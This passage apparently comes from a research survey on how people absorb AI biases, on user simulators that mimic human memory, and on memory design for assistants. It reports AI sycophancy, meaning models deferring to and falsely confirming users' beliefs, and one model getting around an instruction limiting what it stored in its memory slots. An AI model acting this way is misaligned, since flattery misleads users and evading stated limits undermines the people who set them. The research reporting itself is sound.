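The bias did not grow when people replaced the classifier. A second group of people, who had seen the first group's answers, chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time. Among participants who then saw the second group's answers, the share of "more sad" responses went from 50.6% to 51.5%, which could easily be chance. These participants also changed their minds in only 11.3% of trials when another person disagreed with them, less often than other participants did when the classifier disagreed.

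To find out why, the researchers switched the labels. When they presented the classifier's answers as another person's, the share of "more sad" answers still rose, to 55.3% in the last block. When they presented human answers as an AI's, it rose to 54.6%. So people were influenced both by the classifier's answers and by the belief that they came from an AI. Glickman and Sharot suggest that a program's bias is also easier to learn because its answers are more consistent than a person's. If so, GPT-4's uniform answers in the medical bias tests could make its biases easier to learn.

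Different people took part in each stage of the experiment, so nobody received an exaggerated version of their own bias. An assistant that learned from one user's past decisions could exaggerate that user's bias and repeat it back to them.

### Keeping a bias after the model has gone

People can also keep making a model's errors after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) gave participants an invented diagnostic task. Participants decided whether a patient had a disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in an image of a tissue sample. Some also saw a recommendation from a fictitious AI. In the first two experiments, the AI was right on 50 of 60 samples and always wrong on the ten in which 40% of the cells were dark.

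In the second experiment, with 199 people, those working with the AI misclassified 35% of these ten samples, compared with 6% among those working alone. When both groups then worked without the AI, the first group still misclassified 18% of such samples, compared with 5% in the second. In a third experiment, with 197 people, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% when the AI was switched off.

Vicente and Matute consider whether participants were slow to start paying attention again or had learned a new rule from the AI. The second explanation fits better with how participants judged samples that were half dark and half light, which have no right answer. An inattentive person should have no preference on these. But people who had used the AI tended to choose the label it had wrongly given to similar samples. In the second experiment, they chose it for 2.9 out of 5 on average, compared with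 2.2 among people who had worked alone.

Practicing without the AI first did not protect participants from its bias. In the third experiment, half of the participants did the task alone first and misclassified 7% of the critical samples. Once they had the AI's recommendations, they misclassified 37%. The experiments don't show how long an inherited bias lasts, because participants who started with the AI did the task without it immediately afterward.

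These participants rarely made the AI's error before working with the AI, so people can acquire a bias from a model. The model's answers will then agree with the errors they learned from it. Error overlap may therefore rise as people use the model, so a designer who measures it before launch should measure it again later by asking users to answer without assistance.

Warnings make people less likely to copy an AI's errors, but don't fully protect them. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) used the same task and told some people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. These statements are equivalent, but emphasising the errors made people less likely to follow bad recommendations and acquire the bias. A general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also helped, but people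 who received the warning and used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without it.

### Agreeing to please the user

A sycophantic model can falsely confirm a user's beliefs even if it does not share the user's bias. Sycophancy also makes the model's agreement weaker evidence that the user is right. If a model agreed with everything a person said, it would agree as often when they were wrong as when they were right, so its agreement should not change their confidence at all.

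Partial deference has a smaller effect of the same kind. In the example with 12 shared misses, the model disagreed with the person on 26 questions, and the person was wrong on 18 of them. If the model sees the person's answers and switches to them in half of these disagreements, it will reveal only 9 of the person's 30 errors, and the chance that the person is wrong when the two agree will rise from 16% to 24%.

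People may nevertheless prefer such a model. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science in 2026, examined how people respond to AI in personal conflicts. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, the study found that sycophantic answers were common across leading models. These answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the conflict, yet increased their trust in the model and their dependence on it. Personal conflicts often have no correct answer to check against, so the result is better evidence about trust than about missed factual errors. It does suggest that user ratings are a poor way to tell whether a model defers too much.

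A designer can separate deference from a shared bias by asking the model each question with and without the user's opinion. Errors that appear only when the opinion is included come from deference, while those that match the user's in both versions come from the model itself. Everett and colleagues made a similar comparison with clinicians' diagnoses in their trial.

Whether a model defers to doctors or shares their biases also affects who else could catch an error. A deferential model will agree with one doctor who diagnoses Kaposi sarcoma and with another who diagnoses lymphoma in the same patient, so they can discover the problem by comparing diagnoses. If the model shares a bias that is common among doctors, it will lead both of them to the same wrong diagnosis, and a second doctor who consults it may not help.

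### Biases that come from presentation

A model can give the right answer and still bias the user's decision through order, framing or emphasis. For instance, if an assistant lists possible diagnoses alphabetically, Kaposi sarcoma will appear above lymphoma, and a hurried doctor may assume the first item is the most likely.

In their first experiment, Rastogi and colleagues found that people who saw an AI's answer before forming their own anchored on it less when they had longer to decide. In a second experiment, the researchers gave people more time on cases where the AI had low confidence and explained why. This helped people reject wrong answers in these cases, although overall accuracy was about the same as with other ways of dividing the time. This approach would not help with errors that the AI makes confidently.

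In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) call the wider problem "rhetorical misalignment", which occurs when a model's wording leads a person to a worse decision, on average, than they would reach by using the same information rationally. Suppose a treatment helps 70% of patients, and a doctor values a success at +1, a failure at −1 and no treatment at 0. Treating is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If the model reports only that the treatment fails in 30% of patients, and the doctor therefore decides not to treat, the wording has reduced the average value from 0.4 to 0, even though the statement is true.

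The researchers collected 939 answers to US medical licensing exam questions from 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered a question, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then revise their answer. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but averaged across the models, they changed a right answer to a wrong one in 2.8% of cases.

Even when the participant and the model were both right initially, the participant switched to a wrong answer 5.6% of the time after seeing the model's analysis. One question described a patient with earwax who could hear well. The participant answered correctly at first, then switched because the analysis raised the possibility of unnoticed hearing loss. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as loss aversion, since the analysis drew attention to a problem the participant might miss.

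The human experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the analyses also differed in content and some participants might have changed their answers on reflection without reading anything. To separate these effects, Cheng and colleagues replaced the people with two simulated decision makers, both run on the language model DeepSeek-V3.1. They instructed one to reason by Bayes' rule and the other to show human biases. The table shows how many percentage points more often the Bayesian decision maker was right than the biased one.

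| Model that wrote the analysis | Same facts for every model | Each model chose its own facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.3 | 1.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 6.4 |

When all the models worked from the same facts, wording made little difference for the three stronger ones. GPT-5.1's gap of 0.6 points amounts to about two questions out of 363. The gaps were larger when these models also chose which facts to mention. Designers of current assistants should therefore probably worry more about which facts an assistant omits or emphasizes than about how it phrases them. This conclusion depends on how well a model instructed to be biased represents a real doctor.

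### Unfamiliar errors can pass too

People may miss a model's errors even when those errors differ from their own. When the AI was wrong in the tissue experiments, participants could see the evidence against its recommendation, and people working alone seldom got those samples wrong. In the third experiment, 81% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, but many followed it anyway.

In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. They had no clear bias at first, but using a program that overestimated by about 25 points made them overestimate too. In a follow-up, 50 people who used only that program overestimated by an average of 5 points. Participants in the main experiment thought an accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

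Fluent explanations may also hide an unfamiliar error. In the quiz tournaments, the presence of quotation marks correctly predicted which of two explanations players would choose 70% of the time, but it only weakly indicated that the answer was right. When players had no answer or were unsure of theirs, they adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time, although the AI was right in only 73% of these cases. People who know little about a question have no view of their own to compare with the model's answer, so they may miss its errors whether or not those errors are human-like.

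Human-like errors may also be easier to spot. Teachers learn which mistakes students usually make and look for them. A doctor who has studied anchoring might likewise check whether an AI assistant has fixed on the first symptom, but she might have no reason to suspect that it has invented a laboratory result. This knowledge helps most when the doctor has not made the same error herself. If she has anchored on the same symptom, the assistant's answer will look right to her, even if she knows a lot about anchoring.

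None of these experiments directly compares how well people detect familiar and unfamiliar errors. Dreyfuss and Raux found that parents lost more trust in a parenting chatbot when its mistakes were strange, but those answers were obviously useless, so parents did not have to detect subtle errors. Researchers could test detection directly by planting both kinds of error in equally fluent and equally wrong advice. Recording each person's own answer first would let them separate people who failed to notice an error from people who had already made it.

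Even without such a test, a designer can do more about errors that the person and the model don't share than about errors they do. When the model's error is unlike the person's, the person may have the right answer and give it up. An interface that records their answer before they see the model's can at least show them the conflict. In the tissue experiments, people overruled the AI's wrong recommendation about two thirds of the time. When both make the same error, their answers match, so the interface has no conflict to show.

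## Reproducing human memory limits to simulate users

A model that shares its user's errors is a poor check on them, but a user simulator, which plays the user while developers train or test an assistant, may need to make the same errors people do. Developers can use a simulator instead of recruiting people for every conversation, but only if an assistant that does well with the simulator also does well with people. The assistant may do worse with people if the simulator can reread the whole conversation before each reply, while people have to rely on memory.

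### What perfect recall hides

Suppose developers are building an assistant that explains three vital instructions to patients leaving hospital. They count a conversation as a success if the patient can later repeat all three. A real patient has a 50% chance of remembering an instruction they heard once and an 80% chance if they heard it twice. The table shows how often each kind of patient would remember all three.

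| | Each instruction given once | Each instruction given twice |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated patient with perfect recall | 100% | 100% |
| Real patient | 13% | 51% |

The simulator overestimates the patient in both columns, so developers who test the assistant with it will think the assistant is ready when it isn't. Training with the simulator won't teach the assistant to repeat information, because repetition never raises its score. If the developers also reward short answers, training will remove any repetition the assistant already used.

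Simulators already make an assistant's job too easy in other ways. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators played customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. An assistant built on GPT-5.2 succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators also tended to supply names, dates and order numbers at once, where a person might only ask for help with a return. The participants were following written instructions, so the study doesn't show how much of the gap comes from memory.

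### Ten memory tests

In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) directly compared human and model memory. They gave ten tasks to 50 native English speakers in the US and to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and several much smaller ones.

The best known of these tasks is digit span. Participants see digits one at a time and type them back in order. There are two lists of each length, and the lists grow longer until the participant fails both. The score is the longest length at which they got both right. In a second version, they type the digits in reverse. In the N-back task, participants see a stream of letters and say whether each matches the one a set number of steps earlier. In word recognition, they say whether each word has already appeared, and the task ends after three mistakes. In variable mapping, they keep track of who lives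 in which city while people move around.

Three other tasks use a passage that disappears after a few minutes. Participants answer factual questions about it, answer questions about the order of events, or retell it. In the two remaining tasks, participants have one minute to memorize a road map or a set of crafting recipes, then answer questions about routes or ingredients.

To compare a model with people, Wang and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of scores would have to move to become the other. If both sets contain the same number of scores, the calculation is simple: sort each set from lowest to highest, pair the scores off in that order, and average the gaps. Dividing the result by the range of possible scores makes the tasks comparable:

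human-likeness = 1 − (average gap / range of possible scores)

Suppose four people recall 5, 6, 7 and 10 digits on a test scored from 0 to 20.

| Model's scores on four attempts | Gaps | Average gap | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | 15, 14, 13, 10 | 13 | 0.35 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 2, 1, 0, 3 | 1.5 | 0.93 |
| 5, 6, 7, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

The model in the second row has the same average as the people but is marked down slightly because its scores never vary. The measure doesn't reflect which digits anyone got wrong.

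### Asking a model to forget

When given an ordinary description of the digit-span task, all nine models recalled 20 digits, the longest list in the test, while people averaged 6.88. The models' human-likeness was therefore only 0.324. Most models also scored nearly perfectly on most of the other tasks. One exception was Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, which recalled only 9 digits in reverse and did worse than people on N-back.

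Wang and colleagues then tried two prompts. In the first, they told the model that it was simulating a participant in a psychology experiment and described what participants would see. In the second, they added a reminder that people have limited memory and sometimes make mistakes. Averaged over the ten tasks, the second prompt raised human-likeness by 0.133 for Qwen3-30B in its thinking mode, by 0.012 for GPT-5.4 and not at all for Claude Opus 4.6.

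On digit span, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 still recalled all 20 digits after the reminder to act human, while Qwen3-30B dropped to an average of 4.34, well below people. On variable mapping, the reminder raised GPT-5.4's score from 8.84 to a perfect 10, further from the human average of 6.79. The main exception was retelling a story, where the reminder made many models noticeably more human-like.

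A likely reason for these failures is that the digits never leave the context window. To imitate a person, the model has to add errors to a list it still has, as often as people make them and in the same places. Giving GPT-5.4 the complete records of five participants doing the same task moved its scores closer to people's. Records from a different memory task made little difference, even though both tasks test working memory. The model seems to have copied the pattern in the examples without learning anything general about how people forget.

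Uniformly weakening a model's memory would not solve the problem either, because models already do worse than people on some memory tasks. *CogBattery* (2026), a comparison of people with 54 models, found that the models recalled nine-digit lists correctly 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people. But the models correctly reversed three-digit lists only 61% of the time, compared with 96% for people. In a word-learning test, people recalled about 1.5 more words on each successive trial, while the models' recall fell slightly. A simulator that gains nothing from repetition would teach the hospital assistant to repeat itself no better than one with perfect recall would.

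### Forgetting by design

Wang and colleagues had more success when they took the original material away. Their "compactor" works in three steps:

1. The model reads the material and writes notes in a store with four labelled slots. It can overwrite or delete a note, but software rejects a fifth.
2. The software removes the original material.
3. The model answers questions using only the notes.

A simulated patient might label its four memory slots "tablets", "diet", "warning signs" and "next visit", with a short summary in each. If the assistant then explains how to change a dressing, the patient has to drop something or fit the new instruction into an existing note. The limit of four matches the usual estimate for human working memory.

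The table compares people's average scores with those of two models. Qwen3-8B is a small open-weight model, tested here in its thinking mode.

| Task (highest score) | People | GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | GPT-5.4, compactor | Qwen3-8B, compactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit span (20) | 6.88 | 20.00 | 19.00 | 7.00 |
| Reverse digit span (20) | 5.90 | 20.00 | 12.00 | 8.00 |
| N-back (1) | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
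| Word recognition (100) | 34.5 | 100.0 | 19.2 | 46.6 |
| Variable mapping (10) | 6.79 | 8.84 | 8.68 | 6.88 |
| Map (15) | 10.98 | 15.00 | 14.92 | 13.78 |
| Crafting recipes (15) | 12.57 | 15.00 | 14.96 | 14.18 |
| Order of events (10) | 7.96 | 9.80 | 8.58 | 7.60 |
| Factual questions (10) | 7.08 | 10.00 | 9.54 | 8.24 |
| Retelling a story (1) | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

With the compactor, Qwen3-8B's average human-likeness rose from 0.602 to 0.865. The strongest models gained less, with GPT-5.4 rising from 0.626 to 0.743 and Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.603 to 0.672. Llama 3 8B, a weak model, scored 0.766 with an ordinary prompt and no memory limit, so it matched people's scores better than GPT-5.4 did with the compactor.

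The digit-span results show why the compactor affected models so differently. Claude Opus 4.6 still recalled 20 digits, so it must have put at least five in one of its four slots. Its instructions said that people form chunks of one to three items and forbade packing a long run into one slot. But the software limits only the number of notes, not their length, so a capable model can get around the restriction. By contrast, Llama 3 8B recalled no digits.

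The instructions also weaken the evidence from the models that did match people. Four slots with one to three digits each hold between 4 and 12 digits, so a model that follows the instructions will score near the human average. Qwen3-8B's score of 7 therefore reflects, at least in part, what the researchers told it about people. However, the slots do seem to improve the match. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-8B write one short summary of the material and answer from that, and the compactor matched people's scores better than this version did.

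### The right score with the wrong mistakes

Wang and colleagues examined simulators' wrong answers and found that a simulator can recall as many digits as a person and still fail in a way that people don't. Models given the reminder about limited memory typically reproduced the whole list with one or two digits changed in the middle. Of their wrong answers, 87% had the correct length, compared with 55% of people's. Models using the compactor often gave the beginning of the list correctly and left off the end. For example, one answer was 3 1 0 3 4 when the list was 3 1 0 3 4 1 3 1.

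The researchers also calculated how often a digit was wrong when the digit before it was wrong.

| | Chance that the next digit is also wrong |
|---|---|
| Models reminded of limited memory | 56.1% |
| People | 71.2% |
| Models using the compactor | 94.1% |

The prompted models often recovered after a slip, and people did so less often. The compactor almost never recovered, because its lists stopped early and left no later items to get right.

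This difference would affect what an assistant learns. If a simulated patient changes one digit of a phone number, the assistant can learn to ask the patient to read the number back. If the simulated patient always forgets the last digits, the assistant will learn to put the important digits first or to give the number in two parts. An assistant trained with either simulator may be badly prepared for a patient who loses their place halfway through and guesses the rest.

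### Predicting which text people will remember

Wang and colleagues tested whether a more forgetful simulator would help choose teaching material that students will remember. They generated ten fictional biographies, each with ten multiple-choice questions, and wrote four versions of each biography. One used middle-school language, another used harder words and sentences, a third stated the key facts twice, and a fourth added irrelevant details. The answers to the questions stayed the same across versions.

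Each of 100 participants read one version of one biography for three minutes, then answered the questions after the text had disappeared. The models did the same task with the ordinary prompt, the two human-simulation prompts and the compactor. The researchers then drew random pairs of texts and checked whether the model and the people had scored higher on the same one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

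With ordinary prompts, the leading models predicted that students would answer every question correctly, so their predictions did not distinguish easy texts from hard ones. Llama 3 8B with the compactor did best, picking the text people remembered better about 65% of the time, 14.7 percentage points above chance and 18 points above the same model without the compactor. The compactor did not consistently improve other models. Even Llama 3 8B ranked the four kinds of text differently from people.

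The experiment could not have measured a good simulator's accuracy very precisely. The 100 people were spread over 40 texts, an average of only 2.5 readers per text, so the human ranking was noisy and even a perfect simulator would have disagreed with it on some pairs. Also, only about one pair in 13 compared two versions of the same biography, which is the comparison that would matter to a teacher choosing how to write a lesson.

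Llama 3 8B's success is also hard to reconcile with its score of zero on digit span using the same compactor. On factual questions, however, it scored 7.56, close to people's 7.08. A designer should therefore test a simulator on something close to the intended task, because an average over many memory tests may hide how well the simulator matches people on that task.

A model may not need to forget anything to make this kind of choice. In *Towards a psychology of machines*, Ulakci and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to rate the memorability of confusing sentences such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house." Before each one came a sentence that either fitted it (Bill has chronic alcoholism) or didn't (Bill likes to play golf). GPT-4 gave higher ratings after a fitting sentence, and its ratings tracked how well 85 people recognised the sentences in a surprise memory test. As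 with the buyer's anchoring, a model can predict a human limit without having it. But a rating only helps an assistant choose between finished texts. To practise a conversation, the assistant needs a partner who actually forgets and then asks a confused question.

### Knowing more than the user

The compactor limits what a simulator keeps from a conversation but doesn't remove what the model learned in training. If the model learned in training what co-trimoxazole does, the simulated patient will follow an explanation that would confuse a real patient.

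Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, describe how this knowledge affects a model's ability to predict human reading. (Linzen also worked on the memory benchmark.) People read a word faster when they expect it, so researchers can test a model by checking whether readers slow down at the words it rates as improbable. For years, models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted reading times better. In studies from about 2022 onwards, the relationship reversed, and the most accurate models predicted reading times less well.

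Oh and Linzen's explanation is that models now predict words that readers can't. Their example is the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo." Suppose a model gives "Tupelo" a probability of 90%, and a typical reader, who knows only that some city must follow, gives it 5%. Researchers usually measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, which in base 2 is 0.15 for the model and 4.3 for the reader. The model's surprisal would predict that the reader passes over the word easily, but the reader slows down.

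Part of this advantage comes from long-term memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most about 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion, and models forget less of their training text. The rest comes from short-term memory. A model can still refer exactly to a name from thousands of words earlier, while someone reading a long Russian novel may forget who a character is. When a text repeats a passage, models predict the repeated words almost perfectly, but people speed up far less than they would if they remembered the passage word for word.

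Limiting either kind of memory can help. Oh and Linzen cite studies in which models matched human reading times better when they were trained on less text or had restricted access to earlier words. In another study, some training on biology and physics texts improved a model's predictions of how people with expertise in those fields read, but too much training made the predictions worse. Simulated users might likewise need knowledge that fits their role, with a simulated nurse knowing more about drugs than a simulated patient. Oh and Linzen call the evidence observational and preliminary because most of it comes from ordinary texts, such as newspaper articles, that don't vary the demands on memory in a controlled way.

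### Learning from what people did

Developers can train a model on records of human behaviour, mistakes included, instead of designing memory limits by hand. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) did this in *Centaur*, using Llama 3.1 70B and Psych-101, a collection of data from psychology experiments. The model learns to predict each participant's next response. If 40% of participants leave the last digit off a certain list, the best prediction gives that mistake a 40% probability. In principle, the model can learn which mistakes people make as well as how many.

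The published version, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, presents Centaur as an alternative to theories that each cover one kind of behaviour, such as choices between gambles. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critique, accepts that Centaur predicted people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. Centaur can also reproduce differences between people. In one task, some participants plan ahead, others mostly repeat choices that have paid off, and many mix the two. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Centaur's own choices in this task showed a similar spread. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) applies this approach to smaller models, and its tests include digit span, N-back and recall.

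*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism that could produce it, so it can't lead to a theory of the mind. That is a serious objection for psychologists, but a developer who only needs a realistic practice partner can do without a theory. *A model without a theory* adds that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. This should worry developers more, because an assistant changes as it trains and will say things to the simulated user that no assistant in the original data said.

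Centaur's training data come from psychology experiments rather than conversations with assistants. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, therefore trained a simulator on what people had typed to chatbots. They used it to train a small assistant, then trained a second copy the same way but with a simulator that was only instructed to role-play a user. In a study, 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

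| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant |
|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing simulator vs untrained | 50.6% |
| Trained with human-data simulator vs untrained | 58.1% |
| Trained with human-data simulator vs trained with role-playing simulator | 57.3% |

Participants detected no benefit from training the assistant with the role-playing simulator, even though the assistant's scores with that simulator had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Using a larger model to role-play the user did not significantly improve results on an automated test, but enlarging the simulator trained on human data did.

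This is the most direct evidence that a more human-like simulated user produces a better assistant for real people. It doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the simulator learned all aspects of how people write to chatbots together. People's preferences between drafts are also weak evidence of what they would remember.

Training a simulator on human data from one setting may not make it realistic in another. Zhou and colleagues tested four models trained to simulate users or write like people, and none resembled the human customers in their study as closely as the best general-purpose models did. One of the four, UserLM-8B, was trained on the same kind of chatbot conversations as Suh and colleagues' simulator, but it sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer service agent. Suh and colleagues' participants were asking a chatbot for help with writing, much like the people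 in the training data, whereas Zhou and colleagues' customers had detailed instructions to follow. Telling GPT-5-mini how real customers behave lowered its overall resemblance to people from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale, on which people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

Developers should therefore aim to make simulated users remember and forget as the intended users do. The 50 adults in the memory benchmark may be a poor guide to what an elderly patient remembers on the day they leave hospital. This does not justify giving the assistant the same limits. The simulated patient has to forget instructions so that the assistant learns when to repeat them, and the assistant must remember them to do so.

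## Choosing what a working partner remembers and forgets

Suppose an assistant helps the doctor treat the lymphoma patient during three months of chemotherapy. It keeps receiving information about doses, side effects, test results and appointments, much of which later changes. The four-slot memory that made simulated patients more realistic would lose most of this. But an assistant that kept everything might give last month's dose as the current one, or bring up something the patient had asked the doctor to forget.

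The designer has five choices to make, each with a human-like option and an unlike one.

| Choice | Human-like option | Unlike option |
|---|---|---|
| What to store | Whatever seems important at the time | Everything the user permits |
| In what form | The gist | The original words |
| How to retrieve it | Recent, important and associated memories come first | Search the whole record for the closest match |
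| When to forget | Unused memories fade | Software replaces or deletes memories by rule |
| What to show the user | A fluent retelling | The original passage and its date |

An assistant's memory can be human-like in some ways and not others. For example, an assistant can rank its memories much as a person does and still keep every word.

### What to store

An assistant that stores only what seems important will probably forget much of what its user forgets. Suppose 100 details from the treatment will matter later, and the doctor will remember 60 of them. If the assistant keeps the same 60, it adds nothing. If it keeps 90, and its gaps are unrelated to the doctor's, the two can draw on about 96, but only if someone consults the partner who has the missing detail.

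Colleagues often divide up what they need to remember, so that one knows the budget and another knows the client. Psychologists call this transactive memory, and it depends on people knowing who remembers what.

That knowledge can go wrong with an assistant. If the doctor makes less effort and remembers only 20 details, the number of details that both lack doubles to 8. The doctor may also assume that the assistant recorded something it didn't. A doctor who has forgotten that the patient reacted to penicillin won't think to ask about it, so the assistant needs to raise such details unprompted.

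Direct evidence on transactive memory between people and language models is scarce. *Facilitating cognitive synergy*, by Lacosse, Duarte and colleagues, describes a planned study in which people and models search memory together. People often recall less as a group than they would separately, and the study is meant to test whether a model partner avoids this loss. The paper reports no results yet, and the task draws on general knowledge instead of memories of weeks of shared work.

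### The original words or a summary

Many assistants use a language model to extract facts from each conversation, then search those facts later. These extracted facts can omit details. For example, a user might say, "Please use type hints everywhere" (type hints are labels in code that state what kind of data each part expects). A summary that records "the user prefers type hints" leaves out that the user wants them everywhere.

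This example comes from *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026), which measured how much such losses matter. An compared a memory system that stored the original conversation in short overlapping pieces with one that stored facts GPT-4o mini had extracted from it. Everything else was the same, including the search method and the model that answered questions. The table shows the share of correct answers on two sets of questions about long conversations.

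| What the answering model received | LoCoMo (about 26,000 tokens per conversation) | LongMemEval-S (about 115,000 tokens per history) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant pieces of the original text | 43.9% | 67.4% |
| Relevant extracted facts | 28.0% | 45.4% |
| The whole conversation | 59.9% | 60.6% |

On the shorter conversations, giving the model the whole conversation worked best. On the longer ones, giving it selected excerpts worked better, although a different model graded the whole-conversation answers there.

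Extraction requires the model to select what matters before anyone has asked a question. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) raises the same problem and adds that a mistake in the first extraction stays in memory and affects later work. An extraction prompt printed in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) includes the warning that "missing a fact means it's lost forever".

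Extracted facts have some advantages over the original text. When An planted facts that fitted the extractor's categories and asked questions that combined several of them, the model passed 81% of the time with the extracted facts and about 25% with the original text. With the original text, the model was also worse at recognising questions the conversation could not answer, and each question cost 65% more. The experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are old, but the gap remained when a stronger model did the extracting.

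Other work also favours keeping the original text. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) varied what one existing system stored, and storing the user's exact words scored best on all four measures. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) finds that extracted facts make the right memory easier to locate, but that discarding the dialogue permanently loses its details.

A designer can store both the facts and the original text, using the facts to find a passage and the passage to answer the question. In An's test on LoCoMo, a combined store scored 42.5%, about the same as the original text alone. The combination also suits a human partner, who will usually remember the gist of a conversation but need help recalling its wording.

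### Ranking memories by recency, importance and relevance

A store that keeps everything needs a way to choose which memories to put in the context window. *Generative Agents* (2023) introduced an influential method in a simulated town of 25 characters run by ChatGPT. Its program scores every memory in four steps:

1. Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of hours, in the simulated world, since the program last retrieved the memory. It falls by half in just under six days.
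2. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when it stores the memory. Cleaning a room got 2, and asking someone on a date got 8.
3. Relevance is the similarity between the memory and the current situation, which the program calculates by turning both into lists of numbers.
4. The program rescales each of these so that the lowest memory gets 0 and the highest gets 1, multiplies each by a weight, and adds them up.

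Suppose the doctor asks which antibiotic to prescribe for a chest infection. The assistant has three memories. Their importance ratings are 9, 6 and 2, and their similarities are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. All the weights are 1.

| Memory | Last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient had a rash after taking penicillin | 3 weeks ago | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
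| The third round of chemotherapy began | 3 days ago | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 1.68 |
| The patient prefers morning appointments | 2 hours ago | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The chemotherapy memory has a recency of 0.995⁷² ≈ 0.70 before rescaling, which is 68% of the way from the lowest value, 0.08, to the highest, 0.99.

The rash memory ranks first even though it is the oldest. But if the model had rated its importance only 3 when the patient mentioned it in passing, its score would fall to 1.25 and the chemotherapy memory's would rise to 2.11. An assistant that retrieved only the top-scoring memory would then miss the possible allergy. The importance rating has the same weakness as a summary, because the model assigns it before anyone knows what will matter.

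The ranking resembles human memory, in which recent, striking and frequently used things come to mind easily. Unlike a person, the program keeps what *Generative Agents* calls a "comprehensive record", so a memory unused for a year can still come first if it is relevant enough.

*Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) still uses importance ratings and weighted retrieval. *Digital Life Project* (2023) added to this method a forgetting rate from the Ebbinghaus curve, which describes how quickly people forget, because the right memories became harder to find as the store grew.

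### Retrieval modelled on the hippocampus

Ranking memories one at a time works poorly when the answer depends on connecting two of them. Suppose someone wants to find a Stanford professor who researches Alzheimer's disease. One document mentions that a Professor Thomas works at Stanford, and another describes his Alzheimer's research. An ordinary search compares each document with the question separately, so it may rank both below documents about other Stanford professors and other Alzheimer's researchers.

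Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *HippoRAG*, based a solution on a theory of human long-term memory. According to the theory, the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, stores memories, while the hippocampus, a structure deeper inside, keeps an index of how they connect. A few cues activate part of the index, which then brings back the full memory. HippoRAG imitates this with a language model and a network of linked terms:

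1. A language model reads each document and extracts simple statements, such as "Thomas, works at, Stanford". The terms become points in the network and the statements become links.
2. The software adds links between terms with similar meanings.
3. When a question arrives, the model picks out its key names, here "Stanford" and "Alzheimer's", and the software finds the matching points.
4. An algorithm called Personalized PageRank spreads probability from these points along the links, repeatedly returning to them so that it stays nearby.
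5. The software ranks documents by how much probability their terms received.

For instance, suppose "Stanford" and "Alzheimer's" each link to three people, and Thomas is the only person linked to both. Someone who starts at either term with equal chance and follows a random link will reach Thomas a third of the time and each of the other four people a sixth of the time. HippoRAG also gives more weight to terms that appear in fewer documents, since these narrow the search more.

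In the original tests, HippoRAG placed 89.1% of the needed documents in its top five results on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require combining documents. The best competing method that searched only once found 68.2%. On HotpotQA, which requires less combining, HippoRAG did slightly worse than the best competitor. HippoRAG was 6 to 13 times faster than a method that searches repeatedly, and about as accurate.

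The method was much worse at finding single facts. In *From RAG to Memory*, Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025) compared it with its successor, HippoRAG 2, and with NV-Embed-v2, the strongest ordinary search model they tested. The table shows the share of needed documents that each one ranked in its top five results.

| | NaturalQuestions (mostly single facts) | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Average of five test sets |
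|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 75.4% | 76.5% | 73.4% |
| HippoRAG | 44.4% | 90.4% | 63.8% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 78.0% | 90.4% | 78.2% |

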